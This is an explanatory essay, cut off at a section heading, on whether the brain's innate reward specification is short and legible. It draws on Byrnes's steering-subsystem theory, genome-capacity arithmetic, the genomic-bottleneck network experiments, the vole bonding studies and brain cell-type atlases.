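# Is the brain's reward specification short and legible?

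## What the claim says and how it could be measured

The brain's reward function is the rule that turns an animal's situation into the signal its learning tries to increase. A burnt paw lowers the signal, and food raises it when the animal is hungry. No one has to teach a baby that pain is bad, so that part of the rule must come from the genome. The parts that come from the genome are called innate drives, or primary rewards. The brain's reward specification is a full statement of these drives and the detectors they rely on. Some researchers think a person could write the specification down as a fairly compact program and check it. Others expect it to be long and irregular, because the hypothalamus and the brainstem, two regions at the base of the brain, contain thousands of kinds of neuron.

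AI safety researchers, as well as neuroscientists, have taken up the question. Steven Byrnes argues in *New version of "Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety"* that the source code of an artificial general intelligence built on the brain's principles will have a slot for a reward function, which its programmers can fill with whatever they want. Those programmers would benefit from knowing what the human reward function contains and whether anyone could read it.

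### Reward and learned value

The vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which an agent acts, receives a number called the reward, and adjusts itself to receive more of it. The programmer writes the reward function, and the agent has to work out everything else. *Cellular Scaling Laws in the Mammalian Brain* (Chen and Macosko, 2026) gives the example of AlphaZero, a chess program whose reward function checks for checkmate and then returns +1 to the winner and −1 to the loser. The function contains nothing about queens or pawn structure. AlphaZero learned to protect its queen because games in which it lost the queen tended to end in −1.

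What AlphaZero acquired along the way is a value function. Reward scores what is happening now, while value estimates all the reward still to come:

V(s) = E[r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …]

Here s is the present situation, r₁, r₂ and r₃ are the rewards at the next steps, E is the average over the ways the future might go, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes distant rewards count for less. An agent can learn V by checking each estimate against the one that follows it. Suppose it moves from situation s to situation s′ and receives reward r. Its error is

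δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

and it moves V(s) up when δ is positive and down when δ is negative. Adam Marblestone, who runs the research organisation Convergent Research and once worked on Google DeepMind's neuroscience team, told Dwarkesh Patel, in *Adam Marblestone — AI is missing something fundamental about the brain* (December 2025), that a good deal of evidence has dopamine neurons broadcasting a prediction error of this sort.

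In the brain, r comes from innate drives and V is learned over a lifetime. For example, nobody is born wanting money, but people come to want it because it leads to food, warmth and the regard of others. Money is therefore a learned reward, and a list of innate drives should not include a rule for it. Most of what an adult wants is learned in this way, so a list that included both kinds of reward would be extremely long.

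### The learning subsystem and the steering subsystem

Byrnes, a physicist who turned to AI safety, splits the brain along the same line in *[Intro to brain-like-AGI safety] 3. Two subsystems*, last revised in January 2026. His "learning subsystem" takes up more than 90% of the brain's volume and includes the cortex, hippocampus, striatum, amygdala and cerebellum. Its algorithms are innate, but its contents are learned. Early in life its outputs are random and useless to the animal (a twitch, say), and experience makes them adaptive.

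The remainder, less than 10% of the volume, is the steering subsystem, roughly the hypothalamus and the brainstem. Emily Gersema, in *Neurobiologists help untangle the brain's life-support network*, lists eating and drinking, sexual and defensive behaviour, and sleep among the things the hypothalamus controls, and Chen and Macosko add breathing and arousal for the steering subsystem as a whole. Byrnes holds that this subsystem does not learn from scratch but carries out rules set by evolution, and that one of its jobs is to send reward signals to the learning subsystem. This, he argues, is why a squirrel's cortex learns squirrel skills and a human cortex learns human ones, though the two run vaguely similar algorithms. The squirrel's brainstem rewards burying nuts in the fall, and the human's, in his admittedly oversimplified example, rewards high social status.

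Byrnes describes these rules with a phrase from software engineering, "business logic", which programmers use for the parts of a program that implement specific real-world requirements, as opposed to the general infrastructure. In his invented example, tax software attaches two particular supplementary forms if the company is in California or Texas, and another if the ledger reaches 500,000. Nobody could derive those rules from a principle, so somebody had to write each one. Byrnes thinks the genome needs to encode a similar collection of rules: when cold, get goosebumps; when the senses suggest a precipice, react with particular signals; when under-nourished, produce a sensation of hunger, start rewarding the cortex for getting food, cut back on fertility and growth, and dull pain.

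The steering subsystem has no direct access to anything the animal has learned, which constrains all such rules. Debt, popularity and soy sauce are patterns in the learning subsystem, and the genome cannot specify a connection to "the neurons for debt" because nothing fixes in advance which neurons those will be. Byrnes gives the example of a mouse. A dark blob expanding in the upper visual field often means a swooping bird, and mice appear to have a brainstem circuit that detects the blob and connects directly to a circuit for running away. The visual cortex might also learn to represent expanding blobs, but the genome could not specify where. The steering subsystem therefore needs its own sensory processing. It uses the superior colliculus for vision, a nucleus in the medulla for taste, and what seems to be a small separate pathway for smell. A full specification of the innate drives has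 to include such detectors, and much of the argument about length concerns them.

This division is contested. In his *New version*, Byrnes lists as opponents evolutionary psychologists such as Leda Cosmides, John Tooby and Steven Pinker, who hold that the cortex contains innate modules, along with Joshua Tenenbaum's school of cognitive science and everyone who describes evolution as having "pretrained" the cortex. If they are right, part of the innate specification is in the cortex, and a count restricted to the hypothalamus and brainstem will be too short, however careful it is. Byrnes also has allies, including the neuroscientist Randall O'Reilly, who endorses the view that the cortex learns from scratch.

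### Who claims what

The most quotable version of the claim that the reward specification is short comes from Patel's interview. Patel was trying to explain how a genome, which holds far less information than the wiring of a brain, can produce an intelligent adult. He reasoned that this is easier to explain if evolution's main contribution is a good reward function, because in Python a reward function "is literally a line", and "a thousand lines like this" take up little space. This was a remark in conversation, and he didn't list the thousand lines or say how he arrived at the number.

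Marblestone said yes, but his remarks don't all support that answer. He called the arrangement "potentially a really compact solution" because the genome doesn't have to anticipate everything a person will come to care about. Learned circuits (Byrnes's thought assessors, or short-term predictors) can tie new concepts to old reactions. He then listed spiders, friends, one's mother, mating, social groups and joint eye contact as things the code must still cover. A little later he described the same code as "bespoke, species-specific, situation-specific crap". Patel objected that a visual system that has to serve both the spider reflex and love sounds complicated. Marblestone agreed, and took this as a reason to expect that much of the genome's capacity goes into wiring up the steering subsystem. When Patel asked how many letters of DNA that might be, Marblestone said he didn't know.

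Marblestone calls the innate rules "compact" relative to the adult desires they give rise to, so there could still be a great many rules. In an essay for the magazine Asterisk, he credits Byrnes with proposing perhaps hundreds to thousands of distinct supervisory signals, each with its own predictor, and says the theory is far from validated in its details.

Chen and Macosko, in a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, argue instead that the steering subsystem is a "high-dimensional" reward function spread over thousands of specialised cell types. They infer this from new atlases of the mouse brain, which sort neurons by the genes they express and show the greatest variety in the brainstem, the hypothalamus and neighbouring deep structures. They take up the business-logic comparison and contrast the brain's reward function with AlphaZero's single win condition. An animal has many ways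 to fail and no second try, so on their account it needs a long list of aversions, from itch, nausea and bitter tastes to loneliness and embarrassment, and an equally varied list of pleasures.

They also cite experiments that link particular items on such lists to particular cells. In rodents, stimulating specific cell groups can drive thirst, air hunger, itch, nausea and something like the experience of social isolation. In humans, stimulation in the midbrain and hypothalamus has produced despair, shame and extreme generosity. These results make it more plausible that the drives are separable. They are much weaker evidence about the length of the specification, which would have to include the conditions under which the brain activates each cell group. An experimenter who activates the cells directly learns only the effects of their activity.

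Byrnes separates two projects that the other accounts tend to blur. The first is to build the parts of the steering subsystem that general intelligence requires. He suspects these include a curiosity drive, perhaps a drive to attend to human speech and activity, and some signals that help to set up the learning subsystem. He thinks a competent researcher might manage this in a couple of tries, though he adds that it might also prove very hard. The second is to reverse-engineer everything else in the human steering subsystem, including the social instincts behind love, guilt and the sense of fairness, as well as disgust, awe, hunger, pain and the fear of spiders. He says this would be far harder. As evidence that intelligence doesn't need these other drives and reactions, he points to high-functioning sociopaths, who understand the world perfectly well while seeming to lack some of the usual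 social instincts.

Byrnes also guessed, with what he called low confidence, that reasonably comprehensive pseudocode for the human hypothalamus would run to maybe a few thousand lines, and certainly not millions. (Pseudocode is a program written for people to read, with the fussier details left out.) This is the closest anyone in the discussion has come to an estimate, but it doesn't quite measure the reward specification. The figure is too high in one respect, because it covers everything the hypothalamus does, including the control of hormones that have nothing to do with reward. It also leaves out the brainstem, where Byrnes expects to find more of the sensory detectors and muscle programs, and that makes it too low. Nobody knows which of these matters more.

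The four estimates are a thousand lines, a few thousand lines, hundreds to thousands of signals, and thousands of cell types. They look similar, but they count different things and come from people who talk to one another. Chen and Macosko thank Byrnes for the idea of the two subsystems and for help with the writing, and they thank Marblestone for conversations. Marblestone's essay largely explains Byrnes's ideas. Four sources that shared no assumptions would be much stronger evidence.

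### Short is one thing and legible another

The claim that the brain's reward specification is "short and legible" combines two properties that don't always occur together. A specification is legible here if a person can read it and then correctly predict what it will do in a case they have not seen. AlphaZero's reward rule is both short and legible. Tax software is long and full of arbitrary exceptions, but it is still legible, because an accountant can open it at any page and say which forms a Texan firm with a ledger of 600,000 must attach. This weakens the argument that the innate drives are beyond understanding because they resemble business logic, which people find tedious but can read.

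A specification can also be short but illegible. Byrnes remarks that a drive to pay attention to human language would need only a classifier that detects speech, which is trivial to build with today's tools. A program could call that classifier in one line. But the classifier would usually be a trained network with many thousands of weights, and someone who read them all still couldn't tell which odd noises it would classify as speech. If some of the brain's innate detectors are like that, the specification could be short by most measures and still contain parts that nobody can read. Compression worsens the conflict between shortness and legibility, because the shortest statement of a rule is often cryptic.

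Labels can also mislead. Byrnes warns that by an altruism-related drive he means some circuitry that helps explain why people often find altruistic acts motivating, not the dictionary's concept of altruism. He expects no neat match between the innate circuits and the English words for emotions. A reader who trusted the label "altruism" on a block of code would therefore predict the wrong things.

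A reward function is legible if a person can say what reward follows from a given situation. That person may still be unable to predict what the animal will do, which depends on V and on everything else it has learned. For example, a person can read AlphaZero's reward rule in a second without being able to predict its moves. Byrnes is pessimistic about reading the learned part. He describes a giant unlabelled world-model, with perhaps millions of entries that keep changing as the system runs, and doubts that people could inspect it fast enough to keep up. This explains some of the appeal of the reward specification, because it might be the one part of a brain-like mind that a person could inspect in full.

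### Three ways to measure the length

Information theory supplies the general notion. The description length of an object x, in a language U, is the length of the shortest program that makes U produce x:

K_U(x) = min { length(p) : U(p) = x }

The subscript is there because the answer depends on the language. In the 1960s the mathematician Andrey Kolmogorov showed that the dependence has a limit. For any two general-purpose languages U and W,

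K_U(x) ≤ K_W(x) + c

where c is the length of a translator from W to U and does not depend on x. When x is huge the translator hardly matters, and people often quote the theorem as a reason not to worry about the choice of language. The reward specification is the bad case for it. If the thing runs to a few thousand lines, a translator can easily be longer than the thing itself, and moving to a language with a ready-made command for "detect a face" can shorten the specification by a large fraction without simplifying anything. The face detector has only moved into the language.

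There are three practical ways to measure the length of the reward specification. The first is to count the information in the genome. Evolution passes on innate drives mainly through DNA, so the genome's capacity sets an upper limit on the specification. Patel put the whole human genome at 3 gigabytes, which allows a byte for each letter. The limit is loose because most of what the genome does has nothing to do with reward. Marblestone notes that even yeast shares much of its genetic machinery with humans, because any cell has to get energy, deal with waste and copy itself. Nobody can measure the reward section separately, since one gene may serve both the gut and the hypothalamus. The genome's instructions are also written in the language of biochemistry and interpreted by a living cell. An instruction that amounts to "form a synapse with any cell that carries this protein" can be brief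 in DNA only because the cell already has the machinery for making synapses.

The number of distinct parts is easier to observe. An atlas can count cell types, and Marblestone argues that the count should track the complexity of innate wiring. Patel had asked him why each reward rule should need its own kind of cell. Marblestone replied that if a connection has to form without any learning, the two neurons must recognise each other, most probably by the receptors and proteins they carry, and an atlas classes neurons with distinctive proteins as a cell type. (He allows that other special wiring rules might work instead.) But the number of types depends on how finely the atlas-makers split their data, and parts do not match rules one for one. Byrnes's under-nourishment rule has a single trigger and at least four effects, only some of which involve reward, and he associates it with one group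 of hypothalamic neurons. By contrast, swallowing is a single behaviour that presumably involves many cell types. In Chen and Macosko's description, it coordinates dozens of muscles in sequence and uses feedback on breathing and on the contents of the mouth and stomach.

Patel and Byrnes have in mind lines of functional description, which set out what the circuit computes and ignore how the neurons do it. This measure is the closest to legibility, but also the easiest to fudge. The code `if looming_blob(): reward -= 10` is one line long because someone else has written `looming_blob`. Written out in terms of signals from the retina, that function might take ten lines or several hundred. The length also depends on how much error the author will tolerate. A description that gets hunger right on ordinary days is much shorter than one that also covers fever, pregnancy and a week without food,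 so a claim about length is not very informative unless it states the tolerance.

### What belongs in the count

All three measures depend on which innate machinery counts as part of the reward specification, and the disputants differ on this. Chen and Macosko write that the steering subsystem is the organism's reward function, and they use swallowing to illustrate its complexity. Swallowing is innate and complicated, but the order in which the throat muscles contract is not a reward. Byrnes lists vomiting, goosebumps and the mouse's escape circuit as steering-subsystem rules, but notes that sending reward signals is only one of that subsystem's tasks.

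One can test whether a piece of machinery belongs to the reward specification by imagining it deleted, with the animal's body and surroundings held fixed, and asking whether the reward would change in any situation. Deleting the sequence of contractions for swallowing would not change the reward for sugar on the tongue, so the sequence doesn't count, however many cell types it uses. Part of a reflex can still count. Marblestone suggests that a flinch at a small dark thing skittering towards the body comes with a negative reward, and that the brain learns to predict the flinch. If so, the condition that triggers the flinch belongs to the specification because the reward depends on it, but the instructions to the muscles do not.

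Sensory detectors easily pass the test, because without the circuit that detects the skittering thing there would be no penalty to apply. Leaving detectors out is the most common way to make the specification look short, and Patel does this in the one-line rules without saying so. But detectors can have several uses. The superior colliculus, for example, detects motion, faces and threats for reflexes as well as reward. Anyone counting fairly would count a shared detector once, however many drives use it, and acknowledge that some of its complexity would exist even if it fed no reward.

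The strengths of the drives vary between people and over a lifetime. Byrnes expects sociopaths and autistic people to have the same circuitry for social instincts as everyone else, but with different settings, some so low that a drive is effectively absent. Chen and Macosko report that puberty, body fat and social dominance all shift the balance between drives. They liken this to a program updating its variables, which they distinguish from learning in the cortex. Byrnes draws the same distinction in his *New version*, noting that `a=a+1` changes a stored value but nobody would call it learning from scratch.

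The specification should therefore include each adjustable quantity, its starting value and the rule for changing it, but not the history of values in any particular animal. This keeps the count finite and the same for the whole species, apart from genetic differences in the starting values. It also makes the specification less legible. Someone who had the complete program for hunger, but not a particular rat's current settings, could tell which way the reward for food will move after a meal but not how large it is now.

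## Setting an upper limit from the genome

The capacity of the genome, which caps the length of the reward specification, takes only a little arithmetic to work out. DNA is a string of four chemical letters, and picking one letter out of four takes log₂ 4 = 2 bits. The human genome has about 3.1 billion letters, so

3.1 × 10⁹ letters × 2 bits = 6.2 × 10⁹ bits ≈ 775 megabytes.

The 3 gigabytes that Patel mentioned is four times as much because it allows 8 bits for each letter.

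Most of these letters probably don't affect survival. Geneticists estimate the share that does by comparing species. Animals that carry a harmful mutation tend to leave fewer descendants, and the mutation dies out. The letters that matter therefore change less than the rest over tens of millions of years, and geneticists call them constrained. In *Evolutionary constraint and innovation across hundreds of placental mammals*, Christmas, Kaplow and colleagues (2023) aligned the genomes of 240 species and used ancient repeated sequences, which they took to be free of selection, as the baseline. They concluded that at least 332 million letters of the human genome, or 10.7%, are constrained. At 2 bits each, that makes 83 megabytes.

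Other methods give smaller numbers. Rands, Meader and colleagues (2014), in *8.2% of the Human Genome Is Constrained*, also tried to include DNA that matters only in some lineages. Chris Ponting, who worked on that estimate, gives it as 253 million letters (63 megabytes) in *Human genetics seen through an evolutionary lens* (2023). Di, Ramesh and colleagues (2025), in the preprint *The landscape of fitness effects of putatively functional noncoding mutations in humans*, infer from variation among living people that mutations are harmful in about 7–9% of the noncoding genome, the part that does not code for proteins. The lowest figure, 157 million letters (39 megabytes), comes from *Identification of constrained sequence elements across 239 primate genomes* and covers only sequences constrained within the primates.

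Assuming a typical line of code is 50 bytes, the 83 megabytes of constrained DNA could hold about 1.7 million lines. Patel's thousand lines would take up 50 kilobytes, or 0.06% of it, and a hundred thousand lines would take up 6%. Even a million lines would fit, though they would leave only 33 megabytes for building and running the rest of the body. The limit therefore makes a specification of several million lines very unlikely, but the sizes in dispute are all far smaller than that.

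The 83-megabyte figure could be too low for this purpose, because a comparison across all placental mammals tends to miss DNA that became important only recently. Ponting cites an estimate that about half of all constrained DNA in placental mammals is specific to particular lineages, and any drives peculiar to humans would depend on DNA of that kind. Christmas and colleagues also found that the fastest-changing genes include those for smell and taste, which feed directly into innate likes and dislikes. The figure could also be too high. A constrained letter can carry less than 2 bits, since many positions tolerate one substitution but not another, and the most constrained genes help to process RNA and lay out the embryo, which have nothing to do with reward.

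Marblestone suggested to Patel that one could narrow the limit by finding which genes distinguish the cell types of the steering subsystem and set their wiring, then measuring how much of the genome those genes occupy. One could then make the same measurement for the genes that distinguish visual from auditory cortex, two areas for which he expects the genome to reuse the same genes.

### The genomic bottleneck

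The limit is a stronger argument against a different idea, that DNA lists the brain's connections one by one. The neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued in 2019 that it cannot, and called the mismatch the genomic bottleneck. *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck* (Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues, 2024), on which Zador is the last author, gives figures for the worm *C. elegans*. The worm has 302 neurons, so a table showing whether each neuron connects to each other one takes 302², or about 90,000, bits. Its genome can hold about 200 million bits, however, so a worm could inherit its wiring diagram as a plain list.

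The human genome is too small to list every connection in the cortex. The cortex has about 10¹⁰ neurons, and Shuvaev and colleagues estimate that a list of their connections would need at least 10¹⁵ bits. That is about 160,000 times the capacity of the whole genome, and about 1.5 million times the capacity of its constrained part. The estimate already assumes that each neuron connects to only a tiny fraction of the others, so leaving out absent connections would not lower it.

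The same calculation applies to the steering subsystem, though the mismatch is less extreme. If a cluster has 10,000 neurons that each make 1,000 connections within it, naming each target takes about 13 bits, so listing every connection would take about 130 million bits, or 17 megabytes. Five such clusters would use up all the constrained DNA. Even where the wiring is innate, then, the genome must mostly encode rules for making connections rather than the individual connections.

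Patel inferred from the genome's small size that evolution worked mainly on the reward function. Shuvaev and colleagues instead asked how much innate ability the genome could encode if the brain's wiring were compressible.

### A small network that generates a large one

They used two artificial neural networks. The larger one, the p-network, performs a task such as recognising handwritten digits. The smaller one, the g-network, represents the genome and only produces the p-network's weights, the numbers that set how strongly each neuron affects the next.

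Each neuron in the p-network has a label, which for the digit task is a string of ten 0s and 1s. Shuvaev and colleagues liken each 0 or 1 to a molecular tag that a real neuron either lacks or carries. They feed the labels of two neurons into the g-network, which returns the weight of the connection between them, and repeat this for every pair of neurons. Because the same g-network sets every weight, it can be far smaller than the p-network.

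They wanted a g-network G that minimises

J = E₀(G) + λH(G)

where E₀(G) is the error of the p-network before it has had any training, H(G) is the amount of information in G, and λ sets the price of extra size. In practice they used the number of parameters for H, fixed it in advance, and then made the error as small as they could.

The p-network starts with random weights and trains briefly on the task. The g-network then learns to reproduce the resulting weights, and its imperfect copy becomes the p-network's starting point for the next round. After 500 rounds, the g-network produces weights that work well before any further training.

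After ordinary training, the full digit network, which has 636,010 parameters, classifies about 98% of new digits correctly. A g-network with 1,973 parameters generated the weights for a version that scored 94% with no training of its own (guessing would score 10%). Shuffling the generated weights reduced the score to chance, so the g-network must have captured how the weights were arranged as well as their typical sizes. Networks that classify colour photographs from CIFAR-10, a standard collection that includes cats and aeroplanes, were harder to compress.

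| Task in Shuvaev and colleagues | Parameters in full network | Compression | Correct before training | Correct after ordinary training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 636,010 | 322-fold | 94% | 98% |
| Handwritten digits | 636,010 | 1,038-fold | 79% | 98% |
| Colour photographs | 1,369,738 | 92-fold | 76% | 89% |
| Colour photographs | 1,369,738 | 361-fold | 56% | 89% |

The head start did not make the photograph network a faster learner. It began higher on the same curve that an ordinary network climbs.

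Transfer to new tasks gave mixed results. When a g-network trained on digits built a p-network, that p-network learned pictures of clothing slightly more slowly than a random one. Shuvaev and colleagues suspect that the digit task was too simple to teach anything general about images. The g-network trained on photographs did better on pictures of house numbers. Starting from it worked as well as copying every weight, with 92 times fewer numbers to pass on. When only the first layer was passed on, the network with generated weights reached 50% correct after about 3.2 passes through the training pictures, compared with 4.8 for copied weights. Passing on only the last two layers made learning slower than starting from scratch, presumably because those layers were tied to the original categories.

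They also tried tasks with rewards. In the video game BeamRider, they compressed a network of 3.3 million parameters about 3,500-fold, and it still played almost as well before training as an ordinary network did after training. They compressed a simulated cheetah's running network only 4.9-fold. Without compression, the cheetah often learned to tumble along on its head or slide on its back, which earned about as much reward as running. Cheetahs with compressed networks ran normally. When they raised gravity by half, the compressed networks did badly at first but recovered much faster than the uncompressed ones, which had to unlearn these ways of moving.

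These experiments do not measure the length of a reward function, because in the games and the cheetah task the experimenters supplied the reward, as a score or as speed with a penalty for force, and the g-network encoded behaviour. They are more relevant to innate detectors. At four bytes a parameter, the 1,973-parameter g-network takes up about 8 kilobytes, the size of 160 lines of code, and yields a fairly good digit detector. A genome could hold a great many detectors of that size. However little DNA they took up, though, a reader could learn almost nothing from the 1,973 numbers, as with the weights of a speech classifier.

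There are good reasons not to apply these ratios to real brains. Shuvaev and colleagues improved both networks by gradient descent, which calculates a direction of improvement for each step, and evolution has no equivalent. Their loop also writes what the p-network has learned back into its genome, which they acknowledge is biologically unrealistic. And the best ratios are in the thousands, while a fully specified cortex would need hundreds of thousands or more. They argue that this gap should shrink with scale, since the smallest possible g-network grows only with the logarithm of the number of neurons. Labels of ten binary digits are enough for 800 neurons, and 34 would be enough for ten billion. But that is only the minimum for giving every neuron its own label, and it is an open question whether a g-network near that minimum could build a useful cortex.

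Still, the small size of the genome does not by itself show that the cortex starts out blank, because, according to these results, a short rule can produce a large network that already works. Byrnes's view that the cortex learns from scratch needs other evidence.

### Growth rules are not a readable program

The genome contains instructions that cells carry out as they divide, move and connect, rather than a drawing of the finished brain. Some very short instructions can produce large structures. Shuvaev and colleagues give the example of "connect to your four nearest neighbors", which lays out a grid of any size. Other rules use particular proteins on the surface of other cells to guide growing nerve fibres, or repeat one module across a whole region. Some of the detail need not come from DNA. In the visual cortex, neurons that prefer lines at a similar angle sit together in columns, and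 models show that such columns can form by themselves from simple rules that depend on the neurons' own activity.

Simple rules of this kind also have limits. Shuvaev and colleagues point out that repeated modules cannot encode specialised knowledge, such as a rat's innate fear of the smell of a fox or how to build a web. Many innate drives need this kind of knowledge, which has to come from something less uniform.

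This complicates the conversion from bytes to lines. Let D stand for the whole process of development, including the cell that reads the DNA and the body around it. D turns the genome G into an innate circuit, so G is one description of that circuit in the "language" D:

K_D(circuit) ≤ length(G)

A reader needs a description in a language such as Python, and by Kolmogorov's theorem the limit then becomes

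K_Python(circuit) ≤ length(G) + c

where c is the length of a Python program that does what D does. That program would have to simulate a growing embryo, and it could be far longer than G. The figure of 1.7 million lines is therefore only a change of units. It puts no firm ceiling on the code a person would have to write.

The error can go in either direction. Suppose a drive depends on a receptor protein with 400 amino acids. DNA uses three letters for each amino acid, so the protein alone takes 1,200 letters, or 300 bytes, while describing the drive might take only the word "cold". But a few letters that control when a group of cells stops dividing could alter a circuit in ways that take pages to describe.

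Any detail of the drives that evolution had to choose, and that does not follow from physics, the body or early experience, must be recorded in what parents pass on, which is mostly DNA. This limits how many arbitrary exceptions like those in tax software the drives can contain, whatever language is used to describe them. It does not limit regularities that development produces without extra inherited information, though a written description might still have to spell them out.

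### How much DNA changes one drive

Closely related species sometimes differ sharply in a single drive, so we can ask how much DNA separates them. Prairie voles, small North American rodents, form lasting bonds with a mate. They prefer to huddle with their partner and often attack unfamiliar voles of the opposite sex. The closely related meadow voles do not form such bonds.

For years it seemed that a few hundred letters of DNA might switch on a social drive, the bonding of prairie voles with their partners. Two hormones, oxytocin and vasopressin, seemed to control bonding, and each acts through receptor proteins on neurons. Prairie voles have far more oxytocin binding than promiscuous voles in the nucleus accumbens, a part of the striatum involved in reward, and drugs that block the oxytocin receptor prevented bonding. Near the gene for one vasopressin receptor, prairie voles also have a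 distinctive stretch of short repeated DNA whose length varies between individuals. According to *The neural circuits of monogamous behavior*, a review, that variation correlated with male social behaviour, and raising the amount of the receptor in one brain region of a non-monogamous vole strengthened its preference for a partner.

Other researchers have since disputed the effect of the repeated stretch. *Individual Variation in Social Behaviours of Male Lab-reared Prairie voles* reports that differences in social behaviour between laboratory males are not heritable and are only weakly associated with the density of the vasopressin receptor. This is only limited evidence about the difference between species, but it undermines the idea that the receptor gene simply turns bonding up or down.

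The oxytocin result was more surprising. In *Oxytocin receptor is not required for social attachment in prairie voles*, Berendzen, Sharma and colleagues (2023) used CRISPR to make three lines of prairie vole, each with a different disabling mutation in the receptor gene. One mutation added a single DNA letter. Chemical tests confirmed that none of the lines had a working receptor. Each mutant lived with a normal vole of the opposite sex for a week, then chose between that partner and a stranger. Males and females of all three lines huddled more with their partners. In most groups the mutants also attacked strangers much as normal voles did, though males of one line did not clearly attack strangers more than partners. Mutant mothers raised some pups to weaning, though fewer and lighter ones than normal mothers did. Mice without the receptor lose all their pups because they cannot release milk.

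Berendzen and colleagues offer two explanations for the conflict with the earlier drug studies. The drugs may also have acted on other receptors, or voles that lack the receptor from conception may develop another pathway that compensates for its absence. They found no increase in oxytocin or vasopressin that would point to such compensation, but could not rule out subtler changes.

Later work from the same laboratory shows that the receptor does matter. In *Loss of oxytocin receptor function disrupts neural signatures of pair bonding* (September 2026), Long, Hoglen and colleagues note that mutant voles develop a partner preference more slowly and are friendlier to strangers. They recorded activity in the nucleus accumbens as the animals met and bonded. Mutant females investigated an unfamiliar male less than normal females did, and their accumbens responded less when they sniffed him. Mutant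 males investigated unfamiliar females more than normal males did and never struck them. After bonding, the mutant females' accumbens responded to their partners much as it does in normal females.

These studies show how hard it is to carry out the deletion test on a gene. The test requires everything else to stay fixed, but when a gene is removed from a fertilised egg, the animal grows its whole brain without it. Berendzen and colleagues propose removing the receptor from chosen brain regions in adults, which would come much closer to meeting that requirement.

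Even a clean result would measure only the difference between two species' reward specifications, which could be much shorter than either specification. Suppose the bonding drive were a long program that ended in a line such as `reward += k * partner_contact`, with k at 0 in meadow voles and 5 in prairie voles. The two species would differ by one character, but we still wouldn't know how long the code for recognising a partner is. Adding one receptor made a non-monogamous vole more attached to its partner, which fits this picture, since the rest of the machinery must already have been there. Marblestone told Patel that only a tiny number of genes separates humans from chimpanzees, social instincts included. We would expect few changes whether the two species share a short specification or a very long one with a few altered settings.

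## Counting the cell types of the hypothalamus and brainstem

The genome sets only a loose limit on the length of the reward specification. Neuroscientists can estimate the length more closely by counting the kinds of neuron that the genome builds. If each innate rule needs its own wiring, and innate wiring needs distinct kinds of neuron, then a brain with many kinds of neuron in its steering subsystem would have many innate rules. Since 2023 researchers have had good counts of these kinds for the mouse and rougher ones for humans, but it is harder to work out what the counts imply about reward.

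### Sorting neurons by their RNA

Chen and Macosko recount that for about a century, anatomists classified neurons by their shape, connections, electrical behaviour and a few marker proteins. In the retina, researchers found dozens of types this way and could often match a type to one computation, such as responding to upward motion. The method worked less well in and around the hypothalamus, where the boundaries between types were hard to draw.

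Single-cell RNA sequencing instead sorts neurons by gene activity. Nearly all of an animal's cells carry the same DNA, but each kind of cell uses a different selection of genes, and a gene in use produces RNA copies of itself. Researchers break a piece of tissue into single cells, or into bare cell nuclei, which are easier to get out of tangled brain tissue. They trap each one in a droplet, tag the RNA in each droplet with its own barcode, and sequence everything together. The barcodes let them count the RNA copies of each gene in each cell. Software then groups cells with similar counts into clusters, and when atlas-makers report a number of "cell types" they are usually counting these clusters.

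Sequencing destroys the tissue, so researchers know only roughly where each cell sat. To recover the positions, they use MERFISH. They cut a brain into thin slices, apply fluorescent probes in several rounds, and photograph each round. Each gene has its own pattern of lit and dark rounds, so a spot that follows the pattern marks one RNA molecule from that gene. The method covers from hundreds of genes to a little over a thousand, and researchers pick the ones that best tell the clusters apart.

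### What the atlases contain

*A high-resolution transcriptomic and spatial atlas of cell types* (Yao, van Velthoven and colleagues, 2023) is based on sequencing about 7 million cells from all parts of the adult mouse brain, roughly 5% of its cells. After removing damaged cells, pairs of cells that had stuck together, and debris, Yao and colleagues grouped the remaining 4 million into 5,322 clusters, 5,205 of them neuronal. They arranged the clusters in a hierarchy of 34 classes, 338 subclasses and 1,201 supertypes, then located them by imaging 500 genes in 59 slices of a male mouse's brain. *A molecularly defined and spatially resolved cell atlas* (Zhang, Pan and colleagues, 2023) is based on imaging more than 1,100 genes in about 8 million cells.

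The types are spread very unevenly across the brain. Yao and colleagues find that the lower part of the mouse brain, which includes the hypothalamus, has many more types of neuron than the upper part, which includes the cortex, but that its types are more alike, while those in the upper part differ greatly. Chen and Macosko, who plot data from another 2023 mouse atlas by Langlieb, Sachdev and colleagues, find the greatest variety in the brainstem, hypothalamus, thalamus and pallidum. They report that in the cortex, striatum, hippocampus and cerebellum, largely the same types recur from one subregion to the next.

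Chen and Macosko call the cell types of the hypothalamus and brainstem "highly discrete, bespoke", whereas Yao and colleagues found that types in the lower part of the brain are closely related. Both descriptions could be right, since software can reliably separate two clusters by differences in a few genes. How closely related the types are matters for the length of the specification, because a hundred variations on one kind of neuron would take much less space to describe than a hundred kinds with nothing in common.

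The human data are more limited. For their 2023 atlas of the whole human brain, Siletti and colleagues analysed the RNA of millions of cells from about 100 tissue samples, according to Axios' *New brain map reveals thousands of cell types* (2023). BBC Science Focus reports that they found more than 3,000 cell types, compared with just over 100 in earlier studies of parts of the cortex. Those studies may have sorted cells into broader types, so the difference is not a reliable measure of how much variety lies outside the cortex. As in the mouse, much of the variety lies deep in the brain. Popular Science's *New human brain atlas is the most detailed one we've seen yet* highlights the midbrain, the hindbrain and a large group of "splatter neurons" below the cortex, which it links to innate behaviours and bodily functions.

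Tadross, Steuernagel and colleagues (2025), in *A comprehensive spatio-cellular map of the human hypothalamus*, sequenced nuclei from eight donors and added published data from three more, for a total of 433,369 nuclei, 166,475 of them from neurons. At the finest level they found 413 clusters of neurons, which they compared with 320 from their earlier mouse atlas. About a third of the human clusters (131) had no match in the mouse, and 70 mouse clusters had none in humans. Some of the mismatch arose because the two atlases covered slightly different tissue, but in the middle of the hypothalamus, which both covered well, 30 of 91 human clusters were still unmatched. A list of innate drives worked out in mice may therefore need substantial revision before it fits people.

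Even single parts of the hypothalamus are still getting their first full counts. The paraventricular nucleus helps control appetite, social behaviour, the organs, and the release of pituitary hormones, yet no complete census of its neurons existed when Li and co-workers (2026) set out to catalogue them. *A multimodal spatial atlas of transcriptomic, morphological, and electrophysiological cell type densities* (Verasztó, Roussel and colleagues, 2026) begins to link the mouse brain's gene-based cell types to the shapes and electrical properties that earlier anatomists relied on. Two clusters that differ in gene expression but share a shape and a way of firing might well do the same job.

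### How the number of types grows

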